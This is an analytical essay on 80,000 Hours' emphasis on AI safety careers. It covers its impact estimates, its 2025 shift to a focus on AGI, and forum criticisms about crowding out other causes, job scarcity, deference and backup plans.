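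For 2019, 80,000 Hours forecast between 600 and 4,000 points under the revised weighting and expected to advise between 100 and 400 people. It hoped eventually to reach 10,000 points a year. At that level, it thought it would account for a significant fraction of everyone working on AI safety and could help build a network of more than a hundred people in AI policy.

### What the plan changes can show about cause

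The records show that some people moved into AI and believed 80,000 Hours had helped them, and in some cases the records also show how. Cullen, a law student, had expected either to donate from a corporate lawyer's salary or to practise environmental or prison law. In 2017 an adviser suggested AI policy and put Cullen in touch with some of those already working on it. Through these contacts Cullen found an internship, and the Center for the Governance of AI later offered Cullen a job. Cullen and 80,000 Hours both thought this was unlikely to have happened otherwise.

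In other cases, 80,000 Hours' influence is less clear. Caleb W, an official in New Zealand, already wanted to reduce existential risks when he asked for advice in 2017, though 80,000 Hours may have helped him find a better way to do it. He went on to a highly ranked security studies degree in Washington, and estimated that there was a less than 50% chance he would have done so without 80,000 Hours. Otherwise, he would probably have taken a less prestigious degree in New Zealand with the same aim.

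People are poor judges of what they would have done without a given piece of advice. Between 2015 and 2018, they could also have heard about AI risk from Bostrom's book, coverage of AlphaGo or friends in effective altruism. When 80,000 Hours asked 13 people behind its 100-point changes what had mattered most, five named its one-to-one advice, four named conversations with people in the community, and two named its online research. It acknowledged that it often only brought forward a change that would have come later. To allow for this and for changes that might have happened anyway, it cut its impact estimates by amounts ranging from under 20% to over 80%.

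It also divided credit poorly between organisations. If one group spends 49 hours helping somebody change career, another spends one hour, and the change needs both, each can claim full credit, so the benefit is counted twice. If either group's help would have been enough, neither can claim any credit. 80,000 Hours described this problem itself and had not found a better method. Many of its recruits also had help from FHI or CEA, so adding up the three organisations' claims would not give a reliable total.

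On average, people took about two years from first using the site to making a 10-point change, so those who reported one in 2017 had typically started reading in 2015. Some had therefore found 80,000 Hours before it published any problem profile on AI. The AI articles may still have changed their minds, but the plan changes recorded in one year are a poor measure of the effect of that year's advice.

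The count also leaves out most of the people the advice harmed or put off, since they had little reason to fill in a survey. 80,000 Hours began formally recording changes for the worse in 2018 and had found only five.

A comparison group would have provided much better evidence. In 2018, 3,800 people joined the waiting list for advice, and more than 1,000 were still waiting that December. If 80,000 Hours had chosen at random among equally promising applicants, it could have checked a few years later how many people in the advised and unadvised groups worked on AI. Instead, it chose the people it thought it could help most. That was a reasonable use of scarce time, but those people were also the most likely to succeed without the advice.

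Even a perfect count of plan changes would not show whether the new careers did any good. Garfinkel was one of the highest-rated examples in the 2016 review. Wiblin had met him at Yale, discussed his plans over dinner and recommended *Superintelligence*. Garfinkel became an AI governance researcher and later criticised the book's main arguments on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He may well have done more good by criticising those arguments than he would have by accepting them, but 80,000 Hours had awarded the points for his career change before anybody knew what work he would do.

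### The 2025 decision

The organisation went much further on 20 March 2025, when 80000_Hours and Bowerman (2025) announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would put its active effort into helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI is roughly what 80,000 Hours had earlier called human-level AI.

80,000 Hours kept its older material online but said it would do less to promote articles unrelated to AGI. It expected to publish no new ones for the foreseeable future, and became more selective about listing unrelated jobs on its job board. Work on pandemics or nuclear weapons could still qualify if it would help the arrival of AGI go better. The changes were larger for the podcast staff than for the advisers, because the podcast had covered many subjects while the advisers already favoured people interested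 in AI.

The main reason was that 80,000 Hours now thought it plausible that companies would develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It cited public forecasts, research on what might limit the growth of AI systems, and the views of people inside the leading companies, who know the technology well but have an interest in its success. It also thought people had limited time to influence AGI before governments and companies settled on laws and norms, and that it didn't have enough staff to cover AI safety well along with everything else.

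Some commenters on the forum were unhappy with the change. One, Rockwell, wanted 80,000 Hours to start a separate organisation for AGI and keep its own name for broad advice, since no newer group could quickly replace it. Another, zdgroff, worked on AI full-time but thought the uncertainty was too great for a central organisation to commit to one cause. Cody Fenwick replied for 80,000 Hours that its website did not convey how urgent the organisation considered the problem. He didn't see the change as a clear break, because 80,000 Hours had called AI the most pressing problem for many years.

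The record mostly supports Fenwick on the direction of the change. AI scored highest in 2016, and the first two priority paths in 2018 were in AI. In its review of 2018, 80,000 Hours had already decided to focus on people who could enter those paths and suggested that others give one-to-one advice on global health and factory farming. In 2025, it similarly pointed readers interested in other causes to organisations such as Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good.

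By 2025, 80,000 Hours was giving up almost all new research on careers outside AI because it thought the next few years might be decisive. This degree of focus was new. In 2018, four of its five priority problems were not about AI, and it was still researching careers in biorisk and operations management. The 2025 decision also depended much more on when AGI would arrive than the 2017 ranking had. If AGI takes until 2060, readers interested in other problems will have lost years of new advice, and the people 80,000 Hours hurried into AI might have done better to train for longer.

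## Did 80,000 Hours put too much weight on AI?

Readers objected to 80,000 Hours' emphasis on AI long before it changed its strategy in 2025. Between 2018 and 2020, mostly on the Effective Altruism Forum, they complained that AI was crowding out other causes, that the advice sent many people after few jobs, and that readers trusted 80,000 Hours so much that they had no backup. Critics often treated these as a single complaint, but a person can accept one and reject the others.

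### Did AI crowd out other causes?

The pseudonymous author EarlyVelcro responded to the new key ideas page by posting *Does 80,000 Hours focus too much on AI risk?* (2019) on the forum that November. EarlyVelcro thought the page now put "a single, narrow focus on recruiting people to AI safety" above everything else. 80,000 Hours mentioned climate change and nuclear war there, but set them aside as not neglected enough. It offered global health and factory farming mainly to people who didn't want to focus on the long-term effects of their actions. EarlyVelcro thought this was unfair, because spreading better values today might also change the distant future. The remaining alternative was pandemics, which 80,000 Hours ranked below AI.

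EarlyVelcro also doubted that AI deserved the priority it was given. Advanced AI might be several decades away. Researchers seemed to be giving up the idea of a sudden jump in AI's abilities, which made it harder to see how much of the safety work would help. MIRI had stopped publishing openly, so outsiders couldn't check whether its research was useful. Some leading safety researchers now expected AI to be safe without further effort from effective altruists.

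One of those researchers replied in the comments. EarlyVelcro had quoted the researcher's estimate of a 90% chance that AI would be safe. The researcher called that number very uncertain and thought the remaining 10% chance of catastrophe was worth reducing. Ten per cent was the top of Wiblin's range in 2017, so someone EarlyVelcro had cited as an optimist was at least as worried as 80,000 Hours had been. The researcher added that AI Impacts had sought out optimists to interview, so its interviews couldn't show what most researchers believed.

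Todd replied that the page listed nine priority paths, of which only two were directly related to AI safety. It also recommended other options and explained why personal fit might make a different problem the better choice for somebody. His reply didn't address the risk itself. Another commenter found the count "slightly disingenuous" because many of the other paths could help AI safety indirectly, but accepted that Todd hadn't meant it that way.

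The August 2018 list of ten paths shows what the commenter had in mind. Apart from the two AI paths, only biorisk was plainly about one threat. A China specialist, a grantmaker or an operations manager might well work on AI, and a trader might donate to AI work. But they might also help prevent pandemics, so counting all these as AI paths would be just as misleading. The order of the list is probably a better guide to what a hurried reader would remember, and the AI paths came first and second. One-to-one advice also leaned towards AI, since AI policy alone accounted for about a fifth of the people 80,000 Hours advised in 2018.

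Todd's colleague Howie Lempel conceded more. He could see why readers thought AI dominated the page, since most of the other paths were about building up the movement or its abilities. He also agreed that the past year's content had been "particularly heavy on AI", and expected AI to make up a smaller share over the next few years.

### What readers thought 80,000 Hours believed

Todd had written that he didn't think many readers would come away believing that the whole movement should focus on AI alone. In early 2020 another colleague, Brenton Mayer, tested a similar claim. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, a public list it maintained until early 2023, Mayer asked several highly engaged members of the community how important they thought 80,000 Hours considered AI, compared with other ways of improving the long-term future. He then asked the staff for their real views. The members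 thought 80,000 Hours valued AI careers two to five times as highly as it actually did. They also thought it wanted about twice as much of the community's labour to go into AI as it really did.

This was an informal poll of a few people, so the numbers are rough. But the people polled were among 80,000 Hours' best-informed readers, and they made the error you would expect from reading EarlyVelcro's post. In its review for 2020, 80,000 Hours accepted that from about 2017 to 2019 it had given the impression of focusing on AI to the exclusion of other promising areas.

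80,000 Hours treated differences of up to three points as close calls, and a factor of two to five is only 0.6 to 1.4 points on its old logarithmic scale. So the misunderstanding was smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. It could still have changed the decision of someone who was well suited to both AI and pandemics and was choosing between them.

It was also hard to correct. 80,000 Hours considered announcing that most effective altruists should not work on AI, but a similar announcement about earning to give had once influenced people much more than intended. It chose milder measures, such as releasing Garfinkel's interview and publishing longer lists of promising problems and careers. By July 2022 it thought its recent content had, if anything, understated AI's importance. Lempel's forecast therefore seems to have been correct until 80,000 Hours changed its strategy in 2025.

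### Readers who cared about other things

80,000 Hours admitted that it had undersold other ways of protecting the long-term future, but not that it should do more for readers whose main concern was poverty or animals. In April 2020 it explained on the forum how it divided its effort. More than half went to English-speaking people aged 20 to 35 who might have at least a 5% chance of success in a priority path. About 30% went to other ways of tackling its priority problems, or problems that might become priorities, and 20% to a wider range of roles and problems. The split varied between its services.

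| Service | Main focus in April 2020 | Provision for other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | Key ideas page, priority problems and priority paths | No new detailed articles on global health or animal welfare |
| Podcast | Priority problems and possible future ones | About 20% of episodes |
| Job board | Priority problems | About 20% of the time spent on it |
| One-to-one advice | People with at least a 5% chance in a priority path or one close to it | Very little |
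| Headhunting | Priority problems | None planned |

These figures don't settle the argument with EarlyVelcro, because AI was one of seven priority problems and 80,000 Hours did not say how much of the 80% of effort that went to those problems was for AI.

The statement disappointed a former community organiser, who wrote that most local organisers and CEA staff had a favourite cause but still ran impartial events, much as civil servants with political opinions give impartial advice to ministers. Todd answered that 80,000 Hours' duty was to improve other people's lives as much as possible, so it had to put its effort where it expected the most benefit. He also worried about a "bait and switch", in which people come for advice on one cause and find that the staff would prefer them to work on another. He wanted people who thought poverty was most important to give the advice on poverty.

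That is a reasonable division of labour for an organisation with about 14 staff, or two to three for each of its priority areas. But it only works if someone else does the other part. Todd reported in the same statement that 80,000 Hours had become the most common way for people to find effective altruism, and he called the lack of alternatives an acute problem. In 2020 a newcomer who wanted to help the world's poorest people was quite likely to start with an organisation that had decided not to write for people with that goal. 80,000 Hours had admitted in its review for 2019, written before the statement came out, that it should have done more to tell people what it would not cover, since others might then have filled the gaps sooner.

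### Many readers, few jobs

By late February 2019 forum users were sharing *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, by a pseudonymous applicant who had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying. The applicant had tried for 20 positions in the movement within a year and received no offers. The hours listed for the applications add up to about 300, and employers paid for the applicant's time in only four of the 20 cases. The applicant gave up on three applications and one employer decided to hire nobody, but other employers turned the applicant down after a final interview or a two-day trial.

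The applicant sometimes felt the movement's message was "when we said that we need people, we meant capable people", though they knew nobody had literally said this.

The post is weaker evidence about AI careers than about jobs in the movement generally. The applicant mostly sought work in grantmaking, operations, biosecurity and research support. A few of the jobs were at organisations concerned with AI, but none was in technical safety research. One commenter had a better year, spending about 100 hours on applications and getting a place on a research programme at FHI.

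The post still raises a puzzle that applied equally to AI safety. Why would a field that 80,000 Hours had called talent-constrained reject talented people? Suppose ten safety teams have 20 vacancies between them for engineers who can work out why a machine learning experiment has failed, and 1,000 people apply. If only 12 of them have this skill, the teams hire 12, reject 988, and still have eight vacancies and the money to fill them. A shortage of people with the skill holds the field back, yet the average applicant has a 1.2% chance of a job. Another thousand clever applicants without the skill would fill none of the eight vacancies. If each of the first thousand spends 15 hours applying, the medical applicant's average, they spend 15,000 hours between them, or more than seven years of full-time work, to fill 12 jobs.

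The odds in this example are close to a real estimate. Richard Ngo, who worked in AI safety, wrote in *The career and the community* (March 2019) that someone who gets an offer from an organisation like Open Philanthropy is in roughly the top 1% of its applicants. If each application has an independent 1% chance of success, a person who applies for 20 jobs has an 82% chance of getting none. The medical applicant may have been a strong candidate who got the most likely result.

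Ngo called "talent-constrained" "a very misleading phrase". By then 80,000 Hours had started to talk about shortages of particular skills instead, but he thought this could also mislead people, since reputation and contacts often matter as much as skill. He was more concerned about social pressure. The people who gave advice and money in the movement mostly worked at its organisations, and younger members admired them and wanted to join them. Each organisation had a reason to encourage as many applications as possible, and its jobs became more prestigious as it rejected more people.

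He recommended that most new graduates spend their first few years building career capital elsewhere. He thought they would find better mentors, earn more and learn whether a field suited them, and he guessed, very uncertainly, that they might come back more than ten times as useful. Since the end of 2017, 80,000 Hours had advised nearly the opposite, which was to enter a priority path directly or go to graduate school.

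Ngo did not put all the blame on 80,000 Hours. During his job search he had been convinced that it would be easy to get into AI safety, but he couldn't remember reading this in any 80,000 Hours article. He had mostly picked up the idea from other students.

In April 2019, a writer who was about to join 80,000 Hours' staff replied to the job-seekers in a personal capacity. The writer thought most people's best options were outside the movement's organisations. 80,000 Hours featured jobs inside them so often partly because it was more likely to hear about them, rather than because it had compared them with everything else. It had also shifted its attention to mid-career and senior roles, which discouraged younger readers. The writer advised people to work out which of their own options would do the most good, instead of imagining a single ranking of careers for everybody.

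This is good advice for coping with a rejection, but less helpful to someone deciding whether to apply. To make a personal list, people need to know their chances, and 80,000 Hours gave them little information about them. A forum critic had complained in 2018 that its career reviews used a scale of 1 to 5 to rate how hard it was to compete for a job, without explaining what the numbers meant.

80,000 Hours listed part of this as a mistake in its review for 2019. It had published an article about good jobs outside the movement, but thought it should have written more short pieces and raised the subject on its podcast. It did expand its job board, almost entirely with jobs outside the movement's organisations. It also regretted that it may have put too much work into AI policy before the people pioneering that career path had settled on how to describe it.

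EarlyVelcro had made a stronger claim, that more than 99.9% of people could not do productive safety research, so the advice was almost useless to nearly everyone who read it. Even if 80,000 Hours' readers were no better suited to this research than the general population, the remaining 0.1% of its 834,000 visitors in 2016 would have been more than 800 people. Wiblin put the whole field at fewer than 100 in 2017, so the advice could still have reached enough suitable people to multiply the field several times over. This is a good defence of publishing it, but it doesn't explain what the other 833,000 visitors should have done.

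### Deference and backup plans

The 2018 critic argued that most people who aimed at such competitive careers would end up following their backup plans, so 80,000 Hours should advise them on those plans as carefully as on their first choices. The critic found almost no concrete advice of this kind. As a last resort, 80,000 Hours' career planning tool suggested moving back in with one's parents and returning to last summer's job at the deli. The critic pointed out that some people can't live with their parents, and that the deli might not hire them.

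80,000 Hours replied that it already told readers to choose a "Plan B" they could switch to and a "Plan Z" in case everything went wrong, and that its career reviews often covered nearby alternatives. It doubted that help getting a job at a deli was what effective altruists needed most. It had chosen to concentrate on a few critical skill shortages instead of advising graduates in general, partly because many other people already gave ordinary careers advice, though the critic thought most of that advice was terrible.

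The critic also noticed that 80,000 Hours contradicted itself. In its career guide, it still advised newcomers to build broad, flexible skills, but in its 2017 annual review, which few newcomers would see, it recommended specialised ones. Its 2015 career quiz repeatedly recommended the British civil service to the critic, though it had no question about whether the critic was British. 80,000 Hours later accepted that forum users had "rightly criticised" the article on career capital, and that it should have put a warning on the page a year earlier. It had hundreds of pages of old material and the equivalent of one full-time person for written content, so advice could easily stay online after the staff had stopped believing it.

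Old pages do more harm if readers treat them as authoritative. For *Anonymous contributors answer*, part of a series begun after April 2019, 80,000 Hours asked people whose work it admired to name the organisation's biggest flaws. One thought the advice was generally good but worried that people took it "as gospel", since 80,000 Hours had almost no competition in giving careers advice to effective altruists. Another thought it wrote as if everybody read its corrections, when most people remember only a headline. A third feared the advice would send many people towards jobs that did not exist.

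One contributor wanted 80,000 Hours to start with the problem rather than a list of careers. Making AI safe, they said, would take researchers, but probably also managers, good writers, officials, information security specialists and people who knew the industry. They thought the movement had come to act as though only about ten careers were legitimate, when dozens were. Another contributor said that some of their worst career decisions had been carefully reasoned but felt wrong at the time, and feared that 80,000 Hours' tools made such feelings easier to ignore.

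These are individual opinions from people 80,000 Hours chose, so they can't show how common the problems were. Still, people it respected, including some who otherwise praised its advice, shared the forum critics' worries.

A mathematics graduate later described on the forum how deferring to the movement had gone wrong. Around 2015 people in the movement began to talk about a shortage of talent, and the graduate came to assume that one of its organisations would hire them. So the graduate stopped trying to get good grades and gave up political work, believing that the movement didn't value it. In 2018 they applied for about seven roles, all in the movement, and reached the last stage for four but got none. After more than two years with little or no work, they joined the British civil service in January 2020 and were promoted that November.

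The graduate later saw that 80,000 Hours' articles had advised keeping options open and having a Plan A, B and Z, and did not blame them. They had listened to the version that went round the community, which left this advice out. If that was typical, 80,000 Hours gave the right warning but didn't repeat it often enough to compete with the message about talent.

The warning mattered to most of the people 80,000 Hours was trying to reach. In April 2020, it defined its core audience to include people with a 5% chance of success in a priority path. Out of a hundred people with that chance, about 95 will need another plan. Some will find a related job that is nearly as useful, but they are more likely to do so if they have thought about it beforehand.

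80,000 Hours also made some concessions on deference. In its review for 2019, it accepted that it had paid too little attention to its effect on the movement's culture. In the discussion of the April 2020 statement, one of its advisers wrote that advisers had probably been too ready to tell people what would do the most good, and were trying to correct this.

### If the risk was as large as 80,000 Hours thought

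The strength of the complaint about other causes depends heavily on the size of the risk. If AI had a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, and additional people could help reduce that risk, 80,000 Hours was right to give AI more space than poverty or factory farming, even if it lost some readers' goodwill. If the chance was one in ten thousand, AI should not have been at the top of the list.

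Even the higher estimate would not mean that everybody should work on AI, because each extra person usually adds less as a field grows, and someone with a talent for biology may do more good by preventing pandemics. Whatever the true risk from AI, if 80,000 Hours' best readers thought it valued AI careers at least twice as highly as it did, it had explained its views badly.

The complaints about jobs and backup plans are more serious if the risk from AI is larger, because a capable person who leaves the movement after a year of rejections might have been useful later. However, the best remedy depends on when human-level AI arrives. Ngo's advice to spend several years elsewhere makes sense if the important work is 20 years away, but much less sense for somebody who expects the decisive period to be over by 2030.

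When 80,000 Hours turned its active effort towards AGI in 2025, it and Bowerman acknowledged that this was a bet that might fail, and that some people would prefer it to cover many causes whatever they thought about AI. If the bet fails, 80,000 Hours can change its strategy again, as it has several times. A reader who has spent years training only for work on AI can't change course as easily, and so needs a Plan B more than the organisation does.
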